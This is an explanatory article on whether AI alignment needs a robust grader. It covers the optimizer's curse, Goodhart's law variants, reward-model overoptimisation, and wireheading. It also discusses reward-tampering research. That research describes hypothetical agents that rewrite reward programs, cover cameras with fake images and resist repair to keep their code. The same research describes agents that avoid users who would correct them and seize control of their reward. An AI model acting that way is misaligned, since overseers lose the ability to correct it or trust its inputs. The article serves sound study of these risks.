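# Whether AI alignment needs a robust reward grader

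## What a grader does in an AI system, and what makes one robust

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what their designers intend, including when the systems become more capable than the people who check them. Most methods rely at some point on a grader, which takes a plan, an action or an outcome and returns a score. The grader can be a person, a formula, a suite of software tests or a trained model. The part of the system that proposes plans or takes actions is called the actor. A grader is robust if its highest scores still go to the right things when a capable actor is searching for high scores. Researchers disagree about whether alignment requires a robust grader.

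*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (Turner, 2022) uses a common example throughout, an AI whose designers want it to make diamonds. The actor might propose to buy a press and grow crystals, or to open a mine. The grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would yield on average, so a plan with an even chance of 200 diamonds or none scores 100. This estimate can be wrong, so a plan can score highly without producing many diamonds. Suppose the grader counts well-cut glass as diamonds. A plan to make real diamonds then scores 100, while a plan to fill a warehouse with glass scores 10,000.

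A score becomes a reward only when someone uses it to train a system. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, a grader or some other source supplies a number called the reward, and an algorithm uses that number to adjust the system's internal parameters. A high reward strengthens the computations that led to the action, and a low one weakens them. If a designer only reads a grader's scores for ten plans and carries out the best plan, the scores aren't rewards, because no one trained a system with them. A reward model is a grader that engineers train on people's comparisons of outputs, so that it learns to predict which outputs people would prefer.

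### Graders in current language models

Developers of language models use people, programs and other models as graders, often for the same product. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection, and all later training is called post-training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) divides post-training into three methods. Instruction fine-tuning uses examples of good answers to teach the model the question-and-answer format. Preference fine-tuning uses people's choices between answers to train a reward model, which then scores the language model's own answers. The newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses tasks whose results a program can check. Lambert describes the reward in preference training as a proxy at best, and warns that training tends to over-optimise it unless engineers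 restrain the process.

The automatic check can be a set of test cases for a coding task, or a comparison with the known answer for a mathematics problem. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in which the reward has two parts, one for the right answer and one for the right format. Neither part measures the quality of the prose. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version trained on rule-based rewards alone, had poor language skills and mixed languages in its answers. To fix this in R1, DeepSeek added later training stages that used example answers and preference data.

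No program can check medical advice or an essay in that way. Developers increasingly give the marking to a second language model, the judge, which works from a rubric, a list of criteria for the question at hand. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), which proposes a way to train without the judge, describes rubric-based reinforcement learning as increasingly the default recipe for open-ended tasks. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, set out how the marks become a reward. Each criterion $j$ carries a weight $w_j$, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The judge returns $V_j = 1$ if the answer meets the criterion and $V_j = 0$ if it does not, and the reward is

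$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j V_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

An invented rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for advising emergency care and 3 for asking about current medicines, and subtracts 4 for stating a wrong dose. An answer's score is its total divided by the maximum of 8, so one that advises emergency care but states a wrong dose gets (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. If the judge overlooks the wrong dose, the answer gets 5/8, or 0.625, and training strengthens whatever produced it correspondingly more.

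Developers combine these graders because each has limits. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that preference-based reward models apply almost anywhere but need human comparisons and can be opaque, while automatic checks are reliable but need outcomes that a program can verify. Its method merges rubric scores, global scores and code-based checks into a single reward.

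### What an error costs

How much the glass error matters depends on how the grader is used. A grader used as a training signal shapes the actor and isn't used after training, so its error can do harm only through the plans the actor produces during training. If the actor never proposes a glass plan, training ends exactly as it would have with a flawless grader. If it does propose some, each update strengthens the computations that led to them, and the damage depends on how often this happens and how the learned behaviour generalises. The system might come to propose glass everywhere, or only in answer to one kind of request.

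A trainer can even deliberately use a training signal that doesn't match the goal. Turner gives the example of a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs and starts by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. He compares reward to a chisel, which shapes a statue without having to look like it.

Plesner and colleagues measured how much the quality of the training grader mattered when they trained small Qwen3 models from Alibaba on medical, legal and financial questions. They used various cheaper models as judges during training, then had three frontier models mark the results. They also measured how closely each training judge agreed with the frontier models. On a mixed set of medical questions, OpenAI's GPT oss 20B agreed with them more closely than xAI's Grok 4.20 did, yet the model trained with GPT oss scored 0.37, against 0.46 for the one trained with Grok. The model trained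 with Google's inexpensive Gemma 4 26B scored 0.45. With a very weak judge, LFM2 24B, the smallest Qwen3 model fell well below its score before training. The trained models were fairly small, and the frontier models are themselves language models, so a bias they share with the training judges could go unnoticed. Still, the results count against the idea that a more accurate training grader always yields a better model.

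A grader can also work as a selector after training. For example, the actor drafts sixteen plans, the grader scores them, and the system carries out the one with the highest score. Engineers call this best-of-N sampling, and it does not change the actor. The glass error does no harm unless the drafts include a glass plan, which the system then selects because 10,000 is higher than the score of any correctly graded plan. If one draft in a thousand is a glass plan, the chance of getting at least one is about 1.6 per cent in a batch of sixteen and about 63 per cent in a batch of a thousand. Rejection sampling, which Lambert also covers, combines selection with training. Engineers score several answers, keep the best and fine-tune the model on those.

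The remaining possibility is that the trained agent itself aims for a high score from the grader and picks plans because they will score well. It would choose the warehouse of glass if it could think of that plan, even if no glass plan had ever come up before, so a grading error that is rare in ordinary use can do as much harm as a common one. The grader does not have to exist as a device or a program. An agent could aim for a high estimate from the expert gemmologist it imagines, given a week's thought, and search for plans that would mislead such an expert.

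Turner uses the example of a robot in a maze to distinguish a training signal from the goal a system learns. A person watches through one-way glass and presses a reward button whenever the robot reaches a gold coin. A clever robot could fool the watcher by replacing the window with a screen that shows a false picture. If training has produced a robot that pursues gold coins, it has no reason to exploit this weakness in the grader. If the robot instead pursues the watcher's approval, the screen may be its best plan. Turner presented this case in an imagined dialogue with Evan Hubinger, who helped formulate the terms "outer" and "inner" alignment and who accepted the dialogue as a reasonable picture of his view. In the dialogue, Hubinger agrees in principle but replies that in practice the trainer would need more reward data to rule out a robot that also goes for silver coins, and possibly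 to discourage deception.

### Every plan, or the cases that arise

Outer alignment means finding an objective, such as a grader's score, that captures what the designers want. Inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue that objective. The glass error is a failure of outer alignment. If the grader were perfect but the system had learned to pursue anything that glitters, because only diamonds glittered in training, that would be a failure of inner alignment. *Outer vs inner misalignment* (Ngo, 2022) gives a rough test for a system that behaves competently but badly in a new setting. The test applies the original reward function to the system's behavior. A high reward suggests an outer failure, and a low reward suggests an inner one. The test works less well the further the new setting is from training, because there may be several reasonable ways to extend the reward function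 to it. Ngo treats tampering with the reward mechanism as a separate category.

There are two standards for how accurate the grader must be for outer alignment. The stricter one requires a correct score on every plan a capable actor could conceive. Chess comes close to allowing this, because the whole board is visible and a program can tell from the rules who has won. Turner accepts that rewarding wins is fine there. Plans for making diamonds in the real world have no such limits. Even if every plan had just twenty steps with ten options at each, there would be 10<sup>20</sup> plans, and a million graded training episodes would cover at most one in a hundred trillion of them.

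The weaker standard requires correct scores only on the cases that arise in training. Some researchers have worked with conditions between the weaker and stronger standards. Turner reports that Daniel Ziegler wants to be able to grade every possible training situation that the AI can understand. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, told Turner that across the states the agent can reach, reward need only track what humans would value closely enough that the agent cannot predict where the two differ. This condition gets harder to meet as agents improve, because a more capable agent will predict more of these differences.

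In *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano describes when the weaker standard is enough. Stakes are low, in his sense, if no small number of decisions matters much and people can collect new data and retrain the system before bad behaviour adds up. A new kind of situation may then make the system behave badly for a while, but the situation enters the data, the objective scores it correctly, and retraining changes the behaviour. Let $T$ be the number of decisions, $\rho$ the largest difference in value that a single decision can make, and $k$ the number of decisions that pass before new data can affect the system. The goal is a total shortfall, compared with an aligned system, of at most the order of $\rho k\sqrt{T}$. The average shortfall per decision is then at most of the order of $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$, so going from 100 decisions to 10,000 cuts the bound tenfold. Mathematicians can prove such guarantees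 for convex problems, in which the training error has a simple bowl shape. Neural networks' training error lacks that shape, and Christiano offers only a heuristic argument that something similar holds for them.

The low-stakes assumption fails when a few decisions can do irreversible harm, for instance if a system can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people. People can retrain a system after it wastes money on a warehouse of glass, but not after it carries out a plan that disables retraining. Even when stakes are low, the weaker standard is not easy to meet. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps, and notes that things could still get worse gradually if humans cannot understand what each step does. A grader in that world sees every case that arises but still has to judge each one correctly.

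On one view of alignment, a capable system will find and exploit any error in its grader that it can reach, so designers need a grader that withstands this search. Turner thinks they need such a grader only if they build the system to pursue the grader's verdict. A system that valued diamonds themselves would have no reason to look for plans that fool the grader, and designers might be able to train such a system with a grader that has many flaws.

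## Why picking the highest score selects errors, 2006–2018

Picking the highest score tends to select errors even when the grader is unbiased and nobody is trying to fool it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed this in decision analysis, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. If a decision maker estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option is worth less, on average, than its estimate.

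Call the true values of the $n$ options $\mu_1, \ldots, \mu_n$ and the estimates $V_1, \ldots, V_n$. The estimates are unbiased if $E[V_i \mid \mu] = \mu_i$, which means that repeated estimates of an option would average out at its true value. Let $k$ be the option with the highest estimate and $m$ the option that is really the best. The disappointment from picking $k$ is $V_k - \mu_k$, and

$$V_k - \mu_k \;\ge\; V_k - \mu_m \;\ge\; V_m - \mu_m$$

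The first step holds because the true value of $m$ is at least that of $k$, and the second because $k$ has the highest estimate. The estimate of $m$ is unbiased, so the last term averages zero and the average disappointment is at least zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives this proof and adds that the average disappointment is zero only if the decision maker is certain to pick the best option.

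Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduce Smith and Winkler's simplest example. Three options are each worth 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the average disappointment is also 0.85. Both rise to 1.54 with ten options and to about 2 with thirty.

The average disappointment is largest when the options have equal true values. If the three options are instead worth −1, 0 and 1, the decision maker picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and the average disappointment falls to 0.54. The original paper reported 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixed. The curse shrinks as the best option's lead over the others grows, but more slowly than the original paper reported.

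Errors distort the selection when they differ between plans. Estimates for several ways of developing one oil field may all depend on the same guess about how much oil is there. If the guess is too high, every option looks too good, but the ranking stays roughly the same. Similarly, a grader that adds five points to every plan still picks the same plan.

Researchers still make this mistake. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) looked at 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the past decade of *Management Science*, the journal that had published Smith and Winkler. All but two estimated the benefit of their decision rules with a method prone to this kind of optimism.

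### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence about the true value. The decision maker starts with a prior, a probability distribution for how good such options tend to be, and a second distribution for how noisy the estimates are. Bayes' rule combines them with the estimates, and she picks the option with the highest revised estimate. If true values follow a normal distribution with mean $c$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the errors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the revised estimate is

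$$\hat{\mu}_i = c + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(V_i - c)$$

This moves each estimate towards the prior mean, and moves it further if the estimates are noisier. With $c = 0$ and both variances equal to 1, it halves every estimate. Picking the highest revised estimate then leads to zero disappointment on average, because each revised estimate is already the average true value given all the original estimates, and the decision maker uses no other information to choose.

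When all the estimates are equally noisy, the correction lowers her expectations but doesn't change the ranking. When some estimates are noisier than others, it can change her choice. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction to the result, gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The label on each box is the number of coins plus the difference between two dice rolls. One box has one-sided dice, so its label of 50 is exact. The other nine boxes each contain 45 coins and have twenty-sided dice, and the highest label among them is 60. Someone who trusts the labels picks the box labeled 60 and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

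Ben-Haim objects to the remedy on practical grounds, asking where the decision maker gets these distributions. She can estimate the prior partly from the batch of estimates itself, which statisticians call a hierarchical approach. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, notes that a paper published a year after Smith and Winkler's also used this approach. But the guarantee of zero disappointment holds only if the prior matches how true values arise. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that people's priors are generally too flat, which leaves some of the bias in place.

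It also describes a check that needs no prior. The decision maker picks an option with one set of estimates and then values it with a second set whose errors are independent of the first. The second estimate is unbiased because its errors didn't affect the choice. For an AI system, this would mean using a separate grader that doesn't share the first one's mistakes.

### A worked example

Suppose a grader scores $n$ plans for making diamonds. Each score is the sum of the plan's true value and the grader's error, which are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores therefore have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. If $a_n$ is the average of the highest of $n$ standard normal draws, the top-scoring plan has an average score of $\sqrt{2}\,a_n$. A plan's expected true value is half its score, by the Bayesian formula above, so the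 top-scoring plan has an average true value of $a_n/\sqrt{2}$.

Numerical integration gives $a_n$ as 1.54, 2.51, 3.24 and 3.85 for 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 plans. As a check, Chen and Tyler's (1999) approximation, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5264^{1/n})$, gives 1.54, 2.49, 3.22 and 3.83, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With ten plans, the winner scores about 2.2 on average and is worth 1.1. With a thousand, it scores about 4.6 and is worth 2.3. The winner is worth less than its score on average, but a wider search still finds better plans.

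Now let each plan have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an exploit, like the warehouse of glass, which scores 10 and is worth −5. An ordinary plan beats a score of 10 less than once in a trillion times, so the system picks an exploit whenever there is one among the $n$ plans. The chance that there is none is $0.9999^n$, and the expected true value of the winner is

$$0.9999^n \cdot \frac{a_n}{\sqrt{2}} \;-\; 5\,(1 - 0.9999^n)$$

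For 1,000 plans, the chance that none is an exploit is 0.905. The expected value is 0.905 × 2.29 − 0.095 × 5, which is about 1.6. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

| Plans considered | Average score, no exploits | Average true value, no exploits | Chance of picking an exploit | Average score, with exploits | Average true value, with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.1% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
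| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.0% | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 9.5% | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 63.2% | 8.3 | −2.2 |

With exploits in the pool, the true value peaks at about 1.8 when the system considers roughly 300 plans, and drops below zero at a little over 4,000. The average score keeps rising, so someone who watched only the scores would think the wider search was working better.

The Bayesian correction helps here only if the designer knows about exploits. A designer who assumes that everything is normally distributed will halve all the scores. The exploit's score of 10 becomes an estimated value of 5, which is still the highest, so the system carries out the exploit. A designer whose prior includes exploits would infer that a plan scoring 10 is almost certainly an exploit. The corrected estimate would then be close to −5, and the system would pick the best ordinary plan, which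 is worth about 2.7 when there are 10,000 plans.

### Goodhart's curse

*Goodhart's Curse*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment and other subjects, generalises the problem of the unknown exploit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first alignment researchers, coined the name. It combines the optimiser's curse with Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. For example, IBM once paid its programmers by the line of code, which gave them a reason to write long programs and made the line count a worse measure of their productivity.

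Let $V$ be what people value and $U$ the measure that an AI system optimises on their behalf. A powerful search for high $U$ will tend to end up where $U$ is much higher than $V$, because an unusually high $U$ is often the result of an unusually large error. This can happen even if the system is not hostile to people. A stronger system searches more possibilities, so smaller and rarer errors begin to matter. A method that improves a plan in small steps, each in the direction that raises $U$ fastest, will also move towards errors that raise $U$, even though it does not list the possibilities one by one.

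Arbital uses ten actions to show how picking the highest estimate favors actions with noisy estimates. Five are worth \$10 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of \$2. The other five each lose \$20, but their estimates have a standard deviation of \$100. The highest estimate belongs to one of the bad actions about nine times in ten. A Bayesian who knew both standard deviations would avoid this by heavily discounting the noisy estimates. If she believed all ten estimates had a standard deviation of \$2, she would hardly discount them and would usually pick a bad action.

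A flawed prior defeats the correction because the system then searches for the highest revised estimate, which makes the prior and the noise estimates part of the grader. A wide enough search will find plans for which the prior is too generous or the assumed noise too small. One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* had complained that adjusting the estimates only produces new estimates with the same problem. The proof of zero disappointment shows that this is false if the prior is correct, but no one has a correct prior over everything a powerful AI system could do.

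Arbital argues that even if the system treats $U$ as an estimate of what people want and is cautious where it is unsure, designers must still define what $U$ is an estimate of. Call this formal target $T$. As the system learns, $U$ gets closer to $T$, which removes the errors that came from ignorance but leaves any gap between $T$ and $V$. Arbital gives the example of designers who define human values by some property of human brains. While the system knows little about brains, it treats people's protests as evidence about $T$ and avoids doing what they object to, so its uncertainty hides the designers' mistake. Later it scans a brain in full detail and concludes that $T$, as defined, is highest when people are on heroin. After that, it has nothing more to learn about $T$ from people shouting "stop".

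Arbital says that no one had yet worked out exactly when the curse applies. It credits Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, with the observation that if $U$ and $V$ are positively correlated and jointly normal, choosing the highest $U$ is still the best way to get a high $V$. The first half of the worked example is such a case. Arbital also gives the example of a system that maximises smiles as a stand-in for happiness. Making people truly happy would produce more smiles than usual and so score fairly high, but covering the universe in microscopic smiling faces would score far higher. A grader can therefore rank good plans above ordinary ones and still give a terrible plan the highest score.

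### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The exploit and the normal errors are different kinds of failure, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) names the difference. The paper describes someone who wants to achieve a goal $G$ but can act only on a measure $M$, and distinguishes four ways in which optimising $M$ can break its link with $G$.

In the regressional variant, $M$ is $G$ plus noise, so choosing a high $M$ also chooses high noise, which is known as the optimiser's curse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates are probably better than average but are unlikely to be the best available.

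The extremal variant occurs when optimisation pushes $M$ into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than it was built to measure. Someone who learned from ordinary weather how much damage to expect at each reading will then underestimate the damage from a severe storm.

In the causal variant, someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, a teacher can raise test scores by altering the marks, but the students learn nothing more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a version in language models. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model can learn to score longer answers higher. Selecting for a high score then yields longer answers that are no better.

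The adversarial variant requires a second agent that has its own goals and exploits someone's reliance on $M$. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in colonial India who paid a reward for dead cobras. Some people bred cobras to collect the money, and India ended up with more cobras than before.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that the regressional variant is unavoidable with any inexact measure, while *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest to overcome, using Bayes' rule. Both are right, because the correction gives an accurate expected value for the chosen plan but doesn't make the measure more exact. *Embedded Agency* considers the extremal variant harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as the search widens. The exploit in the worked example is extremal if the system finds it by chance. If an actor studies the grader to find exploits,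 the failure becomes adversarial, and the figure of 1 in 10,000 no longer describes how often exploits turn up.

### The inference to a robust grader

Proponents of a robust grader apply this reasoning to AI systems that can consider far more plans than any designer can review, so the systems are likely to find an exploit if one exists.

The argument depends on wide search because the risk of picking an exploit grows much faster than the benefit of considering more plans. In the worked example, going from 1,000 plans to 10,000 raises the value of the best ordinary plan by only about 0.4, while the chance of picking an exploit rises from 9.5 to 63 per cent. To keep that chance at 9.5 per cent, the designers would have to make exploits ten times rarer, and do so again for every further tenfold increase in search. If the system deliberately looked for exploits, they would have to be rarer still.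 With the same grader, a system that considers ten plans drawn at random is very unlikely to pick an exploit.

The errors also have to be large and to favour bad plans. Without exploits, a wider search keeps improving the result. If exploits were worth 0 instead of −5, a search of 10,000 plans would yield about 1.0, only slightly worse than a search of ten. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether over-optimisation is useless or harmful depends on how likely very large errors are (the tail of the error distribution).

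The remaining premise is that the system selects by score alone. Ordinary plans in the example almost never score above 7, so a person who saw a 10 might inspect the plan and find the glass. Arbital suggests mild optimisation, which stops short of the highest score, and conservative strategies, which stay close to plans that people have already approved. It warns that a strong search could also exploit any flaw in the definition of "mild" or "conservative". Turner later argued that the optimiser's curse varies in strength and is strongest in an agent that searches every possible plan for the highest score.

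## Wireheading and agents that judge by their present values, 2011–2022

An agent that fills a warehouse with glass exploits an error in how its grader scores plans. An agent that can act on the world can also get a high score by taking over the machinery that delivers it. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments with electrodes in the brain. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner let rats stimulate their own pleasure centres by pressing a button, and the rats became so addicted that they forgot to eat and sleep.

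### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), asked which kinds of agent would deceive themselves like this if they could. They based their agents on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected future utility. No real computer can run AIXI, but researchers can use it to work out what a perfect planner with a given utility function would do.

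Normally the environment produces an observation and the agent receives it. Ring and Orseau placed a device between the two, which they called the delusion box, and let the agent program it. If the environment produces the observation $o^e_t$ at step $t$, the agent receives

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

where $d_t$ is a program that the agent chooses as part of its action. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. It stands for anything that gives an agent control over its own inputs, such as access to the hardware that issues its reward.

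Ring and Orseau compared four agents. The reinforcement-learning agent maximises the reward, a number between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of each observation. It programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the box being there, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step, and not using it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

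$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The agent needs to be two-thirds sure that the box exists if honest work earns 0.5 per step, and 91 per cent sure if honest work earns 0.9.

The goal-seeking agent ignores reward and pursues a fixed goal, defined by what it observes. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching that goal. This agent also uses the box, because the box can produce the observations that count as success. If faking success takes three steps and real success takes ten, a chance of just over 1 in 128 that faking will work is enough for the agent to prefer the box.

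The prediction-seeking agent gets a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it programs the box to produce something predictable. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, and it learns nothing about the outside world from observations that the box's program produces. Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. But it would be of little use to someone who wanted diamonds, since it would make them only when it learned something by doing so.

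Ring and Orseau next let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box already gets the maximum reward, and can lose it only if something changes the code that keeps the box running. They analysed a simple case in which the only alternative to the agent's own code is a "simpleton" that sets the box to show zero. The agent's best behaviour is then the same as that of an agent that aims only to preserve its code. A wireheading agent may therefore resist people who try to repair it. Ring and Orseau argue informally for most of this, and assume throughout that each agent maximises the utility function they gave it.

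### Scoring the future with the present function

The usual remedy changes how the agent evaluates its plans. A reinforcement-learning agent of Ring and Orseau's kind predicts the reward it will receive, so if a plan involves rewriting the program that computes reward, the prediction includes the rewritten program's output. A present-utility agent instead predicts what each plan would do to the world, scores the outcomes with its current utility function, and picks the plan with the highest score. It may well foresee that some plans would alter that function, but it does not use the altered function to score them.

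Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, which they revised in 2021, call this current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. They trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work of 2007 on programs that can rewrite themselves. Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, $\Theta_t$ the settings of the reward function at that time, $k$ the present and $m$ the final step. The remedy replaces the first of these sums with the second as the quantity the agent maximises:

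$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The only change is from $\Theta_t$ to $\Theta_k$. The agent cannot alter $\Theta_k$, because those settings were in place before it acted.

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) had proposed a similar design, the observation-utility maximiser, which applies its utility function directly to possible histories of actions and observations. In *Stable Pointers to Value* (2017), Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, compared the difference between a reinforcement-learning agent and Dewey's agent to the difference between mentioning a word and using it. The reinforcement-learning agent maximises whatever the function in its utility module returns, while Dewey's agent uses the function itself to judge possible futures.

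Suppose a program counts diamonds and sends the count to the agent as its reward. The agent can make 100 diamonds, or it can make none and rewrite the program to report a million. An agent that maximises the reward it receives compares 100 with 1,000,000 and rewrites the program. A present-utility agent applies the existing program to both predicted worlds and finds 100 diamonds in one and none in the other. It could still rewrite the program but has no reason to, so it makes the diamonds.

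A more accurate counting program would not have stopped the reward-maximising agent, because the rewritten program reports a million however accurate the original was. A robust scoring rule does not prevent wireheading if the agent pursues the score and can take control of the reward signal. Designers could try to isolate or encrypt the system that computes reward, but Everitt and colleagues do not expect such defences to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable. Wireheading is therefore a reason not to make reward the agent's goal. This supports Turner's side of the dispute, although his later critique of grader-based designs does not depend on tampering.

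### Fake observations

Whether the remedy works also depends on the present function's input. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent never changes its goal but still uses the delusion box, because its goal refers only to observations. Similarly, a function that counts diamonds in a camera image will give a high score to a future in which the agent has covered the lens with a picture of diamonds.

Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the utility function should score the agent's model of the world, which the agent builds from its observations. An agent that has taped a picture over its camera can know that it did so, and its estimate of the number of diamonds need not change. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that sees only four squares of a small grid and can stick fake diamonds onto its view of each. To get the most reward, it covers all four squares with fakes and walks to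 the goal area. But it can also clear its view again, so a model trained to predict its future observations predicts better if it tracks the real diamonds. A reward function that uses this model can reward the agent for moving real diamonds.

A reward function could instead take the agent's whole history of actions and observations, and withhold reward from any history in which the agent faked its observations. Everitt and colleagues show that such a function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. But their proof uses a function that rewards only that policy, and a designer who knew the policy could program it directly.

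The table lists four plans available to an agent whose counting program also counts cut glass as diamonds. Each design picks the plan with the highest number in its column.

| Plan | Real diamonds | Reward received | Present function applied to camera image | Present function applied to modelled world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make diamonds | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rewrite the counting program | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
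| Cover the camera with a picture | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
| Fill a warehouse with glass | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

An agent that maximises reward rewrites the program, and one that scores the camera image covers the camera. An agent that scores the modelled world does neither, but it fills the warehouse with glass. Its model may describe the glass correctly, but its scoring function counts the glass as diamonds. The agent would make the 100 diamonds only if that function distinguished glass from diamonds.

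### Errors that remain without wireheading

Everitt and colleagues say that their designs do not solve the problem of specifying a good reward function. In a present-utility agent, the utility function evaluates outcomes, as a grader would, so the case for a robust grader applies to that function even if the agent never tampers.

People could correct the function when they notice an error, but the agent may have a reason to avoid the correction. In another of Everitt and colleagues' grids, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function starts out rewarding rocks and penalising diamonds. Passing the user's square corrects the function, and the agent can also change the function's settings itself. An agent that maximises received reward sets the function to reward both and collects everything. A present-utility agent that plans ahead leaves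 the settings alone, but it gathers rocks and avoids the user, because after a correction its future self would stop gathering them. Everitt and colleagues count this avoidance as a form of tampering too.

They also describe an agent that plans as though it will keep its present function for good, even though later changes will affect what it does, so it has no reason to avoid or seek a correction. In the grid it passes the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds. But it also has no reason to protect a good function from accidental damage. The result also holds only if the function affects the world solely through the agent's actions. If people could inspect the function, for example, the agent might edit it to convince them that it was cooperative.

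Another approach is to make the agent uncertain about its utility function and have it treat what people tell it as evidence. Dewey had proposed a version of this. In the grid, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows the user is trustworthy. What it learns depends on the designer's assumptions about how people's behaviour reveals what they want. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot test those assumptions within its model. If they are wrong, it may dismiss a correction it should accept. It may also go too far in seeking information, for instance by forcefully interrogating the user.

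Demski distinguished the easy problem of wireheading, which observation-utility agents solve, from the hard problem, which arises when nobody can write down the utility function. For example, a designer might want an agent to satisfy a person without giving it a reason to manipulate that person into being easy to satisfy. Demski doubted that uncertainty about the utility function would solve the hard problem, since it was not obvious how to set up the uncertainty correctly. A present-utility agent can refuse to alter its utility function and still manipulate people if that function depends on their approval.

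The world model can also be wrong. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that his remedy requires an accurate model, but argues that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair point about errors that affect everyday actions, but a wide search can also find the model's rare errors.

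Even an accurate model is not enough if the utility function doesn't match how the model represents the world. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a model that represents 90 per cent confidence in one state of the world as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, the model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A utility function still based on the old format would then encourage the opposite behaviour.

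### Whether trained agents would pursue reward

Ring and Orseau's agents maximise reward because their designers defined them that way. It is less clear what happens when engineers use reward to train a neural network, and two works from 2022 suggest opposite answers.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analysed an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. If people send the agent a large reward whenever they are satisfied with the state of the world, and leave it to work out what satisfied them, it may conclude that its goal is the sending of the reward itself. No observation can refute this conclusion, and it gives the agent an incentive to take control of its own reward.

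In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent, which learns how its actions change the number and tries to raise it. The box is never wrong, so the grader is perfectly robust. But the agent's past rewards fit two hypotheses equally well. It may be getting reward for the state of the world, or for whatever number the camera reads.

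The agent might test the second hypothesis even if it thinks it unlikely. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, 1,000 steps remain, and the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 0.1. It can hold a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward depends on the camera, the card adds 0.4 at every step, so the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000, or 40. If the reward depends on the world, the agent loses at most one step's reward before it gives up, so the expected loss is at most 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. Because the expected gain is larger, an agent that plans to maximise reward will try the card.

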